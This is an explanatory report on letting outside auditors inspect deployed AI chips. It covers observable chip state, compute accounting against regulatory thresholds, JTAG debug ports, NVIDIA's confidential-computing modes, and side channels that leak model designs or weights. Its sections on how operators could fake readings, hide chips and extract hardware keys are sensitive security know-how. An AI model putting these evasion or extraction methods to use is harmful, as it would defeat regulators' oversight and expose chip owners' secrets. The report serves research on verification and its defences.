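# Auditor access to the internal state of deployed AI chips

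## What can be observed inside an AI chip, and who would want to check it?

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the large matrix multiplications behind neural networks. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, where they train AI models and answer users' requests. Some governments have written rules that depend on facts such as how much computation went into a model or which country a chip is in, and researchers have proposed treaties that would depend on similar facts. To enforce such rules, someone outside the company has to check these facts. One way is to examine the chip's internal state: the contents of its memory and registers (small stores that feed the arithmetic units), the code it is running, its settings and its counts of past events. People disagree about how much of that state an outsider needs to see, since more access can expose trade secrets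 or disrupt the chip's work.

### The parts of an AI server

NVIDIA, which designs most of the AI chips in use, sells a server called the DGX B300 that draws 14.5 kilowatts and contains eight AI chips. These chips do most of the arithmetic and are called GPUs (graphics processing units) after their original purpose. Each GPU's processor sits beside 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the data it is working on. Two ordinary processors, the CPUs, run the operating system and assign work to the GPUs. Fast connections join the GPUs to one another, and eight network cards link them to other servers at 800 gigabits per second each.

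Newer machines are larger. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. At 288 gigabytes per GPU, the rack holds about 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and a big data centre has many racks.

Each server also contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which has its own network port and stays available even when the main processors cannot start. An administrator can use it to read temperatures and voltages, look up each GPU's identity number and firmware version, download logs, install new firmware and cut the power, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. None of those readings shows what the GPUs are computing.

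Firmware is the low-level code that runs a component, and most of the parts above have their own. On many devices, Secure Boot blocks any firmware that the manufacturer has not approved. The GPU's firmware matters most here. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that each NVIDIA GPU contains between 10 and 40 small processor cores for housekeeping, and that some of these cores can reach everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. The chip therefore already has hardware that can access its full internal state, but today only the manufacturer controls that access, because it writes and approves the firmware.

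### What an outsider could measure

Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of data that could help to check a claim about a chip's use.

| Data source | What it consists of | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | Weights, training updates and working data in HBM | The model's architecture, and the state of the work at one moment |
| Instructions | The small programs, or kernels, that the CPU sends to the GPU | What type of computation the chip has orders to perform |
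| Network traffic | Data passing between chips | How many chips share a job, and how they divide it |
| Performance counters | Hardware tallies of operations, memory transfers and link use | How much computing took place, and roughly what mix |
| Power use | Watts over time | How busy the chip is, with hints about the type of work |

Memory is the richest source of information and also the most sensitive, because a full copy of it includes the model itself. NVIDIA already lets other companies' devices, such as network cards, read a GPU's memory directly. But Petrie and Aarne note that, when they wrote, such reads were blocked by NVIDIA's version of confidential computing, which runs work in a protected environment that the machine's host cannot read. They add that a skilled attacker might falsify readings that pass through several components on their way out. A list of the instructions a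 chip receives is good evidence only if the chip carries them out.

Counters offer a possible middle way, since they measure work without copying it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) matches several counters to the work they track. Heavy use of the floating-point units suggests high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and heavy traffic on the links between GPUs suggests a job spread over many chips. A count of clock cycles shows little more than how hard the chip is working. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, already counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by an owner who wants lower readings, and firmware interfaces can reach them.

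Power readings are hard to fake without physically altering something, so they are a useful cross-check on other sources. But power alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, according to Ansari, who found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly says that meters fitted outside the chip can confirm energy use and communication patterns, but not the computation inside. Sources that reveal more about the work therefore tend to put more of the owner's secrets at risk. Combining several weaker sources helps somewhat, because a cheat then has to falsify all of them consistently.

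### Operators, auditors and their reasons for distrust

The operator owns or runs the chips and makes claims about their use. The auditor is the outside party that checks those claims, which could be a regulator, a treaty body, a rival state or a hired firm. Many technical papers call these roles "Prover" and "Verifier". A typical claim might be that a cluster of chips was used in March to answer customers' requests and not to train a new model. What the auditor needs to see, and how far either side can trust the other, depends heavily on the setting.

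A domestic regulator has the easiest position. It can draw on courts, inspectors and whistleblowers, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can act as an intermediary. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. In April 2026 Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them. The danger Petrie and Aarne have in mind resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars to pass tests they should have failed.

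An export-control authority first wants to know something narrower, which is whether a chip is still where the seller said it would go and who holds it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies each chip's location and authenticity (The Korea Times, *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*, 2026). The auditor in that arrangement is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. Checking location and identity requires very little of a chip's internal state. But export controls also assume that the authority can tell who is running what on the chip after the sale. A location check would not detect a chip in an approved country serving a customer in a forbidden one over the internet.

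The hardest setting is a treaty between rival states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say the auditor has to confirm that a state's declared uses comply with the rules and that it has no large undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Looking inside chips helps auditors check known data centres but not find hidden ones. Rivals may also have no third party that both would trust to inspect the chips, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives as a reason to consider checks built into hardware. But a state under inspection might help design the checking hardware and plant a weakness in it, and an inspecting state might use the same hardware for espionage or sabotage. Petrie and Aarne mention Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a model for such sabotage.

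### How hard the operator might try to cheat

Security researchers use the word "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, and that can include an otherwise respectable company. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, distinguishes three contexts by how hard the adversary tries, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt the same scale:

- **Minimally adversarial:** attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught.
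- **Covertly adversarial:** attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to escape detection.
- **Openly adversarial:** attackers will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

The scale does not correspond exactly to the three settings. Petrie and Aarne treat companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, along with states under a treaty, as long as those states want others to believe they comply. The two differ mainly in their means, because a company can trust only a few employees with the secret, whereas a state might assign hundreds of specialists. A state that decides to break the treaty openly becomes the third type of adversary and might assign thousands.

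A check's design depends on the kind of adversary it faces. If tampering leaves a visible mark, that may be enough to deter a covert adversary, who fears discovery. An open adversary will accept the mark, so the hardware would have to disable itself when tampered with. The number of chips an attacker must break also varies with the aim. One may be enough to steal a model, while escaping a limit on total computation could mean altering thousands or even millions.

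Existing chips offer limited help with any of this. Much past work on chip security aimed to protect the user from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues stress that in this case the attacker may be the user, who has physical possession of the chip and years to study it.

### Hashes, signatures and hardware keys

Almost every proposal for checking chips relies on three tools from cryptography.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the string begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Suppose an operator computes the hash of a model's weights in March and gives the auditor only those 64 characters, which reveal essentially nothing about the model. If the operator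 reveals the weights in June, the auditor can hash them again, and a match shows that the file has not changed by a single bit since March. This method, called a hash commitment, does not show that the chips ever ran the file.

A **digital signature** shows who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that allows a chip a fixed amount of computation. The issuer signs the licence, and the chip checks it against a public key stored in memory that the chip's owner cannot change. If the owner increases the allowance, the check fails. Secure Boot checks firmware in the same way. A signature does not show that a message is true, so a counter reading can have a valid signature and still be false.

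A **hardware key** is a private key stored inside a chip that even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip uses it to sign messages, proving that they came from that particular chip. To check a chip's location, for example, a server at a known place can send it a random number and time how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the owner extracts the key and copies it to a second chip near the server, the second chip can answer while the first is moved anywhere in the world. Attestation, in which a chip signs a report on its own identity and configuration, also depends on the key staying secret.

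### What changes once a chip is deployed

An engineer with a sample chip on a workbench can attach a debug interface, halt the chip and read or alter almost anything in it. A deployed chip is harder to inspect because it belongs to someone else, who may refuse to let an auditor open the server. It also holds confidential work, so companies worry about their trade secrets and militaries about their capabilities. O'Gara and colleagues add that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push rival developers to move faster. Whatever an auditor collects also becomes a target for thieves.

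Inspections that stop the chips would also disrupt operators' work. NVIDIA describes modern AI data centres as "always-on", and in a large training run the chips usually wait for one another, so a pause in one can idle thousands. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Operators have had to learn to recover quickly, so a brief scheduled pause might add little disruption, but taking chips out of service for inspection would add more. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the extra cost that operators would tolerate at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations demanded it, and 20 per cent with high-level support.

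## What does verification need that debugging does not?

Suppose a training run fails because the model's outputs have turned into "not a number", the value a chip gives for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. The engineer fixing it will want to stop the chip near the fault, read its registers and memory, and perhaps change a value and run the step again. Any detail could matter, so more access is nearly always better. The engineer works for the chips' owner or a supplier the owner has called in, and nobody involved gains from a false reading, so if a counter shows an impossible value, the likely cause is a bug.

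An auditor has a narrower job than a debugging engineer. The auditor checks a specific claim by the operator, for instance that 1,000 chips spent March answering customers' requests, and the operator may have manipulated the evidence to support it. Most of the data in a chip's memory is irrelevant to that claim, and the relevant data has to meet conditions that a debugging engineer rarely has to consider.

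### Conditions on the evidence

The auditor must know that a reading came from the chip in question. O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter whose readings the chip signs with its hardware key. The auditor receives the matching public key beforehand and uses it to check the signatures. An engineer debugging a chip on a workbench doesn't need this proof, and today's hardware reflects that. Ansari compares three designs for metering and finds that adapting the existing debugging counters is the cheapest, but also the weakest against someone determined to cheat.

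A reading can be genuine but out of date. An operator could record a harmless signed reading in February and present it again in March. To prevent this, the auditor sends a new random number with each request, and the chip includes that number in the signed reply.

An engineer can debug by studying only the chip that failed, but an auditor needs records that cover every chip for the whole period. An auditor who sees 990 chips out of 1,000, or 30 days out of 31, learns nothing about the rest, which is where an operator would put anything it wanted to hide. O'Gara and colleagues want trustworthy records of which chips were connected to one another, partly to prevent this kind of selective reporting.

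Debug interfaces such as JTAG usually let an engineer change values, but in an audit that would compromise the evidence. An operator who can write to memory during the check can erase incriminating data. If the auditor has write access, the operator can blame the auditor for whatever the check finds, and also has reason to worry about sabotage.

Verification also needs to protect the company's secrets. An engineer inside the company may see them anyway, but an outsider usually should not, so a good check reveals little beyond the answer to the auditor's question. When no automatic test can produce that answer, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the auditor's representative read detailed records in a controlled place, under the operator's supervision, and leave with only what they can remember.

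### How an audit can fail with full read access

Even if an operator agreed to hand over the entire memory of all 1,000 declared chips, 80 gigabytes from each, at noon on 14 March, the auditor could still reach the wrong conclusion.

Modified software on the operator's server could replace the data on its way to the auditor with a copy prepared earlier. The operator could also change the contents of the chip's memory just before a scheduled reading. Petrie and Aarne put the speed of an H100's connection to the rest of its server at 128 gigabytes per second, and at that rate new data could fill the memory in about 0.6 seconds. Fetching the data from storage would take longer, but a few minutes' warning would be enough.

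Taking a snapshot at a random moment is better, but one snapshot can still easily miss forbidden work. If that work takes up a tenth of the chips' time, a single snapshot will miss it nine times out of ten. The auditor would need 22 snapshots, at independent random moments, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. The forbidden work may also be running on a chip outside the set the auditor is inspecting.

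Baker and colleagues organise the possible failures into four subgoals. They start from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states' nuclear declarations are both correct and complete, and adapt it to AI. The auditor has to establish that:

- 1A: the operator really did the work that it declared;
- 1B: the declared work complies with the rules;
- 2A: the known chips did no large undeclared work;
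- 2B: there are no large undeclared collections of chips.

Subgoal 1B is separate because an operator can be honest and still break the rules, for example by declaring training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hoping nobody inspects it closely.

A cheat will choose the violation that auditors are least likely to discover, so a verification scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part. If auditors would catch 95 per cent of violations under 1A, 1B and 2A but only 30 per cent under 2B, a cheat would choose 2B and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught. Deeper access to the known chips would not raise that chance.

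### The least evidence for each kind of rule

O'Gara and colleagues divide the checks on a chip's work into three classes with different technical requirements. Compute accounting measures how much computation took place. Workload classification distinguishes AI from other work, or training a model from using it. Detailed workload verification establishes facts about the model or its data, such as whether the training set includes material on building weapons. Checking compliance with rules about where chips are or how many are connected requires no information about the work.

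Together with Baker and colleagues' subgoals, this gives a rough match between rules and evidence:

| Kind of rule | Example of a claim | Least evidence that could settle it | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and location | This exported chip is still in the approved country | A signed reply to a timed challenge | Part of 2B |
| Cluster size | No more than 16 chips are connected here | A signed list of chips and their connections | Part of 2B |
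| Compute used | This model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Signed counts from every chip on the site, and a way to link them to the model | 1A, 2A |
| Type of workload | These chips answered requests and did no training | Patterns in counters, power use or network traffic | 1A, 2A |
| Properties of model or data | The training data contains nothing on building weapons | A test on the actual data in a protected environment, with a yes-or-no result | 1A, 1B |
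| No undeclared work | The operator did no other large-scale AI work | A full account of the known chips' time, and a search for hidden chips | 2A, 2B |

Cluster size is harder to check than location, because no single component holds information about the whole cluster. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a server's CPU has data only on its own connections, and a network switch has data only on the devices directly attached to it. Management software can already combine these partial lists, but the operator runs it. Even a correct list can understate a cluster's effective size, because a few tampered devices could pass averaged training updates between two supposedly separate clusters and make them work as one.

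The proposed treaty text *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines a cluster as "covered" if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either computing capacity or memory. To apply that threshold, an auditor would need to know the number of chips and the model of each. The text would also restrict training runs above a certain size to a list of approved techniques. Neither a location check nor a count of operations would help an auditor check that rule, which requires detailed verification.

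*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that inspectors could easily tell permitted work from forbidden work if they could read large amounts of the operator's code. But this access would also reveal the secrets that operators resist inspection to protect.

Some rules can be verified without meeting every subgoal. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how many chips someone may own requires only subgoal 2B, since it does not matter what the chips are doing. A rule that a company must run the model it advertises, and not a cheaper one, requires only 1A. Narrow rules can spare operators a good deal of intrusion, but they may be blunt. A cap on ownership, for example, treats a hospital's chips and a weapons laboratory's chips alike.

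### A reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Governments have actually written rules about the amount of compute used, so it is worth working one through. Take the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from the revoked US order. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives developers a formula for estimating the computation that went into training:

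C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. The Commission puts the peak of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent in the Commission's examples, each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations take 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

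To check a claim about this run, the auditor could collect a signed count of clock cycles from each chip, along with the chip's identity and the start and end times. This would take a few hundred bytes per chip. At 300 bytes each, the records for the whole cluster would total 8.7 megabytes. An 80-gigabyte snapshot from every chip would total 2.3 petabytes and take more than six hours to send over an 800-gigabit network link. The snapshots would also expose the model, and they would be worse evidence for this claim because they wouldn't give a reliable count of the operations that went into the model.

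Cycle counts work best for clearing smaller operators. At a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, even perfectly efficient chips need 1.16 million chip-days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If complete and honest counts for all of an operator's chips total less than that, the operator cannot have crossed the threshold, and the auditor needs no other evidence. A cautious auditor would halve the chip-day figure, because the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, and Petrie and Aarne give the H100's peak for less precise 8-bit arithmetic as 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

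### What a cycle count leaves open

For larger operators, the count gives only an upper limit on the operations performed. The 2.9 million chip-days in the example allow 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at full utilisation, or about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 8-bit arithmetic. Baker and colleagues cite utilisation figures from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the programming. No operator would willingly run a huge training job at 1 per cent, but one could claim 30 per cent, which would put the run at 0.75 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and under the threshold, while really achieving 45 per cent and exceeding it.

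Counting operations directly would remove that uncertainty but introduce another. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take up too much memory. A hardware counter includes these repeats, but the Commission's definition excludes them. The definition also covers computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It does not cover safety tests, or data-generation experiments that fail altogether.

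The same operations on the same chip may or may not count, depending on what the developer does with the results weeks later. No hardware counter could record that later use, so the estimate has to rely partly on the developer's own documents. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent in the estimate.

A regulator can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trained on). A model with 1 trillion parameters reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest that a regulator compare this estimate with the hardware-based one and treat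 a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation.

This is a weak check on a developer determined to lie. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the developer supplies the figures for both, so a developer who cheats carefully can make the estimates agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that direct verification would require access to the hardware. Records from cloud companies are more independent, but they also give only an upper limit on the size of a run, and a developer can split the work among several companies.

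Baker and colleagues use the term compute accounting slightly differently, for a test of whether declared work explains all the time the chips were active. Suppose the auditor believes that a competent operator would reach 50 per cent utilisation. The declared 10<sup>26</sup> operations then explain only 2.3 million of the 2.9 million chip-days. The remaining 580,000 could hide another 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, enough for a secret model well above the EU's threshold. The gap could also arise because an honest operator programs its chips inefficiently. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, but concede that between states this would be a technology transfer.

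### One model or many

A total for the cluster also does not show how many models the cluster trained. The same 10<sup>26</sup> operations could have trained one very large model or 20 models that each fall below the EU's threshold. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to exploit this. An operator could declare that 80 per cent of a data centre is answering requests and 20 per cent is training, when the whole site is training one model. Or it could declare the stages of a single training run as several unrelated runs.

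The proposed remedy is to attach the operation counts to the data. A trusted device beside each chip logs how many operations every chip in the cluster has contributed to the data that its own chip now holds. When a chip sends data to another, the log travels with the data, and the receiving device raises any lower entries in its own log to match.

Keeping a separate log entry for each chip avoids double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000. With a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. For a million chips, the full log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small beside the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. The auditor would need only a signed summary for the finished model, not the log.

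Data from outside the cluster remains a problem. An operator could finish one run, save the model, disguise it as training data and feed it into a "new" run, which would reset the count of operations to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors either inspect incoming data or impose a delay before chips may use it. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a delay of three months, an operator would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. The delay would slow a cheat considerably, but it would also inconvenience honest developers who want to train on recent data, and the scheme is so far only a sketch.

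### Chips that nobody has declared

All these counts come from chips that the auditor knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That search covered large sites and relied on public sources, so an inspectorate with legal powers could do better. Epoch AI had also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a building. It had not traced the other 4.5 million to an owner, and the run in the example needs only 29,000 chips, or 0.14 per cent of the world's stock.

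Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. They would probably find a hidden site with 29,000, but an operator could do the same work on 9,000 chips in under 11 months and stay below 10 megawatts. A cluster at the treaty proposal's limit of 16 H100s would draw little more power than a single DGX B300 server and could fit in an ordinary office building.

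Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, searching for hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring known ones does. Their confidence about known chips depends on a strict regime that gives inspectors physical access and lets them have the power cut if doubts remain. The eight sets of proposals they reviewed still focus more on known chips than on hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory is more promising, since only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory and TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. If that tracking worked, auditors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

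## How do debugging interfaces work, and what can leak through them?

Almost every chip has a built-in debug interface that carries internal values out through a few pins, because engineers cannot attach probes to billions of microscopic transistors. This interface would give an auditor far more access than most audits need, and manufacturers usually disable or lock it before they sell the chip.

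### Reading a chip through a scan chain

The most common debug interface is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, which designed it in the 1980s. It gives access to a scan chain, which is a row of one-bit stores inside the chip. Normally each store takes its next value from the circuit around it. In test mode, it takes the value of its neighbour in the row instead. Suppose a chain of four stores holds 1, 0, 1, 1. In a basic design, an engineer would read it like this:

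1. Stop the chip's normal clock, so that the values no longer change, and switch the chain to test mode.
2. Send one tick of the test clock. Every value moves one place along, and the value at the end comes out on an output pin.
3. Send three more ticks, after which all four values have come out.
4. Switch the chain back to normal operation and restart the clock.

On each tick, a new value also enters the chain through an input pin at the other end. If the engineer feeds in four zeros, the chip restarts with zeros in place of the old values. To leave the chip unchanged, the engineer has to feed the original values back in. Reading and writing are a single operation, so a basic scan chain cannot give an auditor read-only access.

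Modern processors often have a more powerful debug module behind the JTAG pins. *Cultivating Security* (Vafaei, Saha and colleagues) describes the one for RISC-V, an open processor design. With full access, an engineer can halt the processor, step through a program one instruction at a time, change any register and run new instructions. The engineer can also reach memory without going through the processor. This access can begin with the first instruction after the chip starts, before any security software has loaded.

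JTAG moves one bit per clock tick, which makes it a poor way to take memory snapshots but still fast enough to steal keys. At 10 million ticks per second, copying an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take almost 18 hours, while copying a 256-bit secret key would take about 26 millionths of a second.

### Why manufacturers lock the port

MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of common security weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-1191* covers debug ports that don't check who is using them. One example is a home router with a well-protected login page. Someone with access to the router's debug port can halt it before the operating system starts, copy its firmware and alter its data, bypassing the login page. Hiding the port's pins inside the circuit board doesn't help much, because a determined attacker can still reach them. MITRE also lists a device whose port stayed open only during start-up,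 which was long enough for an attacker to extract encryption keys.

Vafaei and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used scan chains to recover keys from circuits for AES and RSA, two standard encryption methods. Those attacks were not on data-centre GPUs, but a GPU's hardware key is just as small and would be a valuable target. An operator who extracted it could sign false reports that appear to come from the chip.

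The simplest defence is to blow a fuse inside the chip after manufacturing, which permanently disables the debugging port. But then nobody can use the port to find out why a chip has failed in a customer's data centre.

Another option is to open the port only to authorized people. AMD's *Authenticated JTAG* (2026) describes how this works on Versal chips, which combine processors with reprogrammable circuits. When the chip uses secure boot, it does not fully enable its JTAG port until it receives a message with a valid digital signature. If the signature is invalid, the chip can log and ignore the message or lock itself down. Fuses can disable the feature permanently. Whoever holds the signing key decides who may debug the chip, so in an audit neither side would want the other to hold it alone.

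The lock itself can also be faulty. MITRE gives an example from a deliberately flawed chip design used in a hacking competition. The port was supposed to check a 512-bit secret but checked only 32 bits, so an attacker would have to try at most 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to work through.

Vafaei and colleagues propose finer-grained permissions, in which an engineer presents a certificate for one particular chip and one level of access. A developer of security firmware can read the part of the chip that holds the keys, while an ordinary developer cannot. The chip also proves its identity to the engineer, so nobody can substitute a software imitation. Auditors would need this too, since an operator might otherwise connect them to a fake chip. The prototype added 0.8 per cent to the area of a small RISC-V processor and 2 per cent to its power use. However, it was a tool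 for development and repair, and a GPU designer would have to control many more paths to the chip's data.

### NVIDIA's three modes

NVIDIA's recent GPUs show how a manufacturer handles the conflict between debugging and secrecy on an actual AI chip. NVIDIA gives the H100 three settings for confidential computing:

- **Off:** the chip works normally, with none of the confidential-computing features.
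- **On:** all the protections are active, and the performance counters are disabled so that nobody can use them as a side channel.
- **DevTools:** programs run much as they do in On mode, but the counters work again, so that developers can find out what is slowing their software down.

A side channel is an unintended source of information about what a chip is processing. Counters can act as side channels because their totals depend on the workload, even though they contain none of its data.

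*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that On mode also disables JTAG and restricts the baseboard management controller, the small separate computer in each server, to anonymous information about the card's health. These restrictions matter because the data in high-bandwidth memory is not encrypted, even in On mode. The GPU needs the data in readable form to do its calculations, so protecting it depends on blocking every path to that memory.

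Outsiders cannot easily confirm that every path is blocked. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) pieces together the design of the H100's protections from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages, because most of the firmware is closed. NVIDIA also does not intend the protections to resist sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the memory.

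NVIDIA's descriptions of DevTools differ. NVIDIA introduced it as a mode with "security protections disabled", but Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encryption stays on and only the counters are unblocked. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2024), a GPU in this mode is clearly identified and fails attestation, the signed check of its identity and configuration, so a customer who checks the chip will find out that DevTools is on. According to the same notes, DevTools supports profiling, which measures a program as it runs, but not debuggers that stop the program and examine it.

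So this hardware cannot allow profiling while keeping its work verifiably confidential. An auditor could not use these counters to check a compute limit while the operator was using On mode to protect a customer's data. Switching modes for an inspection would not help, because the change requires a reset and the firmware wipes the GPU's memory when it restarts, so the counters would become available only after the workload was gone.

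This conflict arises partly because NVIDIA's design turns all the counters on or off together. Firmware could in principle keep the counters hidden and release only a signed daily total. The safety of this approach would depend on how much someone could infer from the totals.

### What counters, power and temperature have revealed

Most of the evidence comes from security researchers who act as a customer spying on another customer of the same server. An older attack, Leaky DNN, used the delays that occur when a GPU switches between two customers' jobs. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), these delays revealed the types and order of the layers in the other customer's neural network.

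Counters on the links between GPUs can reveal which program is running. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found in *NVBleed* that some of the counters on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, also count other users' traffic. By watching these counts change, they could tell apart 18 applications, including deep-learning models and scientific simulations. Their F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications, reached 97.78 per cent. On Google's cloud, they could recognise which 3D character a separate virtual machine was drawing, with an F1 score above 88 per cent. They used P100 and V100 GPUs, which date from 2016 and 2017. NVIDIA has since offered a driver setting that restricts access to the counters.

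Performance counters can also leak information about what a model's users have typed. Many language models contain groups of sub-networks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them, so how much work each expert does depends on the text. *MoEcho* (2025) measured these workloads using the performance counters of an NVIDIA A6000.

Users can read power and temperature on many systems without special privileges. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) collected these readings from an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, about seven times a second for two minutes at a time, and trained a small neural network on them to identify which of four families a language model belonged to. The network was right 89 per cent of the time on average. Within two of the families, it also identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units that relate words to one another)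 without error. The results were similar when other programs were running on the GPU.

The test was easier than that figure suggests. Four of the eight models belonged to the same family, so always naming that family would have been right half the time. The network also only had to recognise designs it had been trained on, and the readings revealed none of the weights. Knowing the design still helps an attacker, however. Chaudhuri and colleagues used it to build imitations of two image-recognition models, then made altered pictures that fooled the imitations. On average, 93 per cent of the attacks also fooled the originals.

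### How close attackers have come to recovering weights

For an AI company, the worst leak would be the weights. Researchers have recovered some of a model's weights from the faint radio waves a working chip gives off. They fed the model known inputs, recorded the signal many times, and calculated which value of each weight best explained the recordings.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) demonstrated this on a GPU for small devices such as robots and cameras. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improved the method and applied it to tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern GPUs. The researchers placed a probe directly over the exposed silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. This took hundreds of thousands of recordings, compared with millions for *BarraCUDA*, and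 required carefully chosen inputs.

Horvath and colleagues also tried a weaker form of access, placing an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, with a pane of glass in between, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. After 2 million recordings, they tried to work out three individual weights, assuming they already knew the seven before each one. The correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight and close to the top for the other two. They conclude that the leak is real but exploiting it from this distance is not yet practical.

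Going from a few weights to a whole model is much harder. Three of the researchers behind *Kraken* also worked on a study of this problem by Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements. Even then, the number of recordings needed to make a working copy grew exponentially with the number of layers:

| Network | Layers | Noise-free recordings needed |
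|---|---|---|
| Simple image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

One reason is that a neural network discards information. By the later layers, different inputs produce similar values, which leaves the attacker with less variation to learn from. Rounding makes the weights even harder to recover, because several candidate weights can give exactly the same result. When Qaiss and colleagues added a realistic amount of noise, they could use 12 million recordings to recover only about a third of the weights in the first layer of another trained network, and fewer than 2 per cent in the second. Copying all of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would require recovering the weights of 96 layers.

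A partial copy can still be useful to a thief. Qaiss and colleagues found that an attacker who had recovered the early layers needed less data to train the rest. Future attacks may also improve on current ones, as *Kraken* did on *BarraCUDA*. Most of this research concerns GPUs. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues point out in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that Google's TPUs and newer chips from companies such as Groq and SambaNova have had little attention, so a lack of known leaks in those chips is weak evidence of safety.

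For now, the main danger to weights comes from access that can read memory. Someone who can read an H100's memory over its connection to the server can copy every weight in it exactly within a few seconds. Counters and power readings can reveal other secrets, including a model's design, the kind of work the chip is doing and some information about users.

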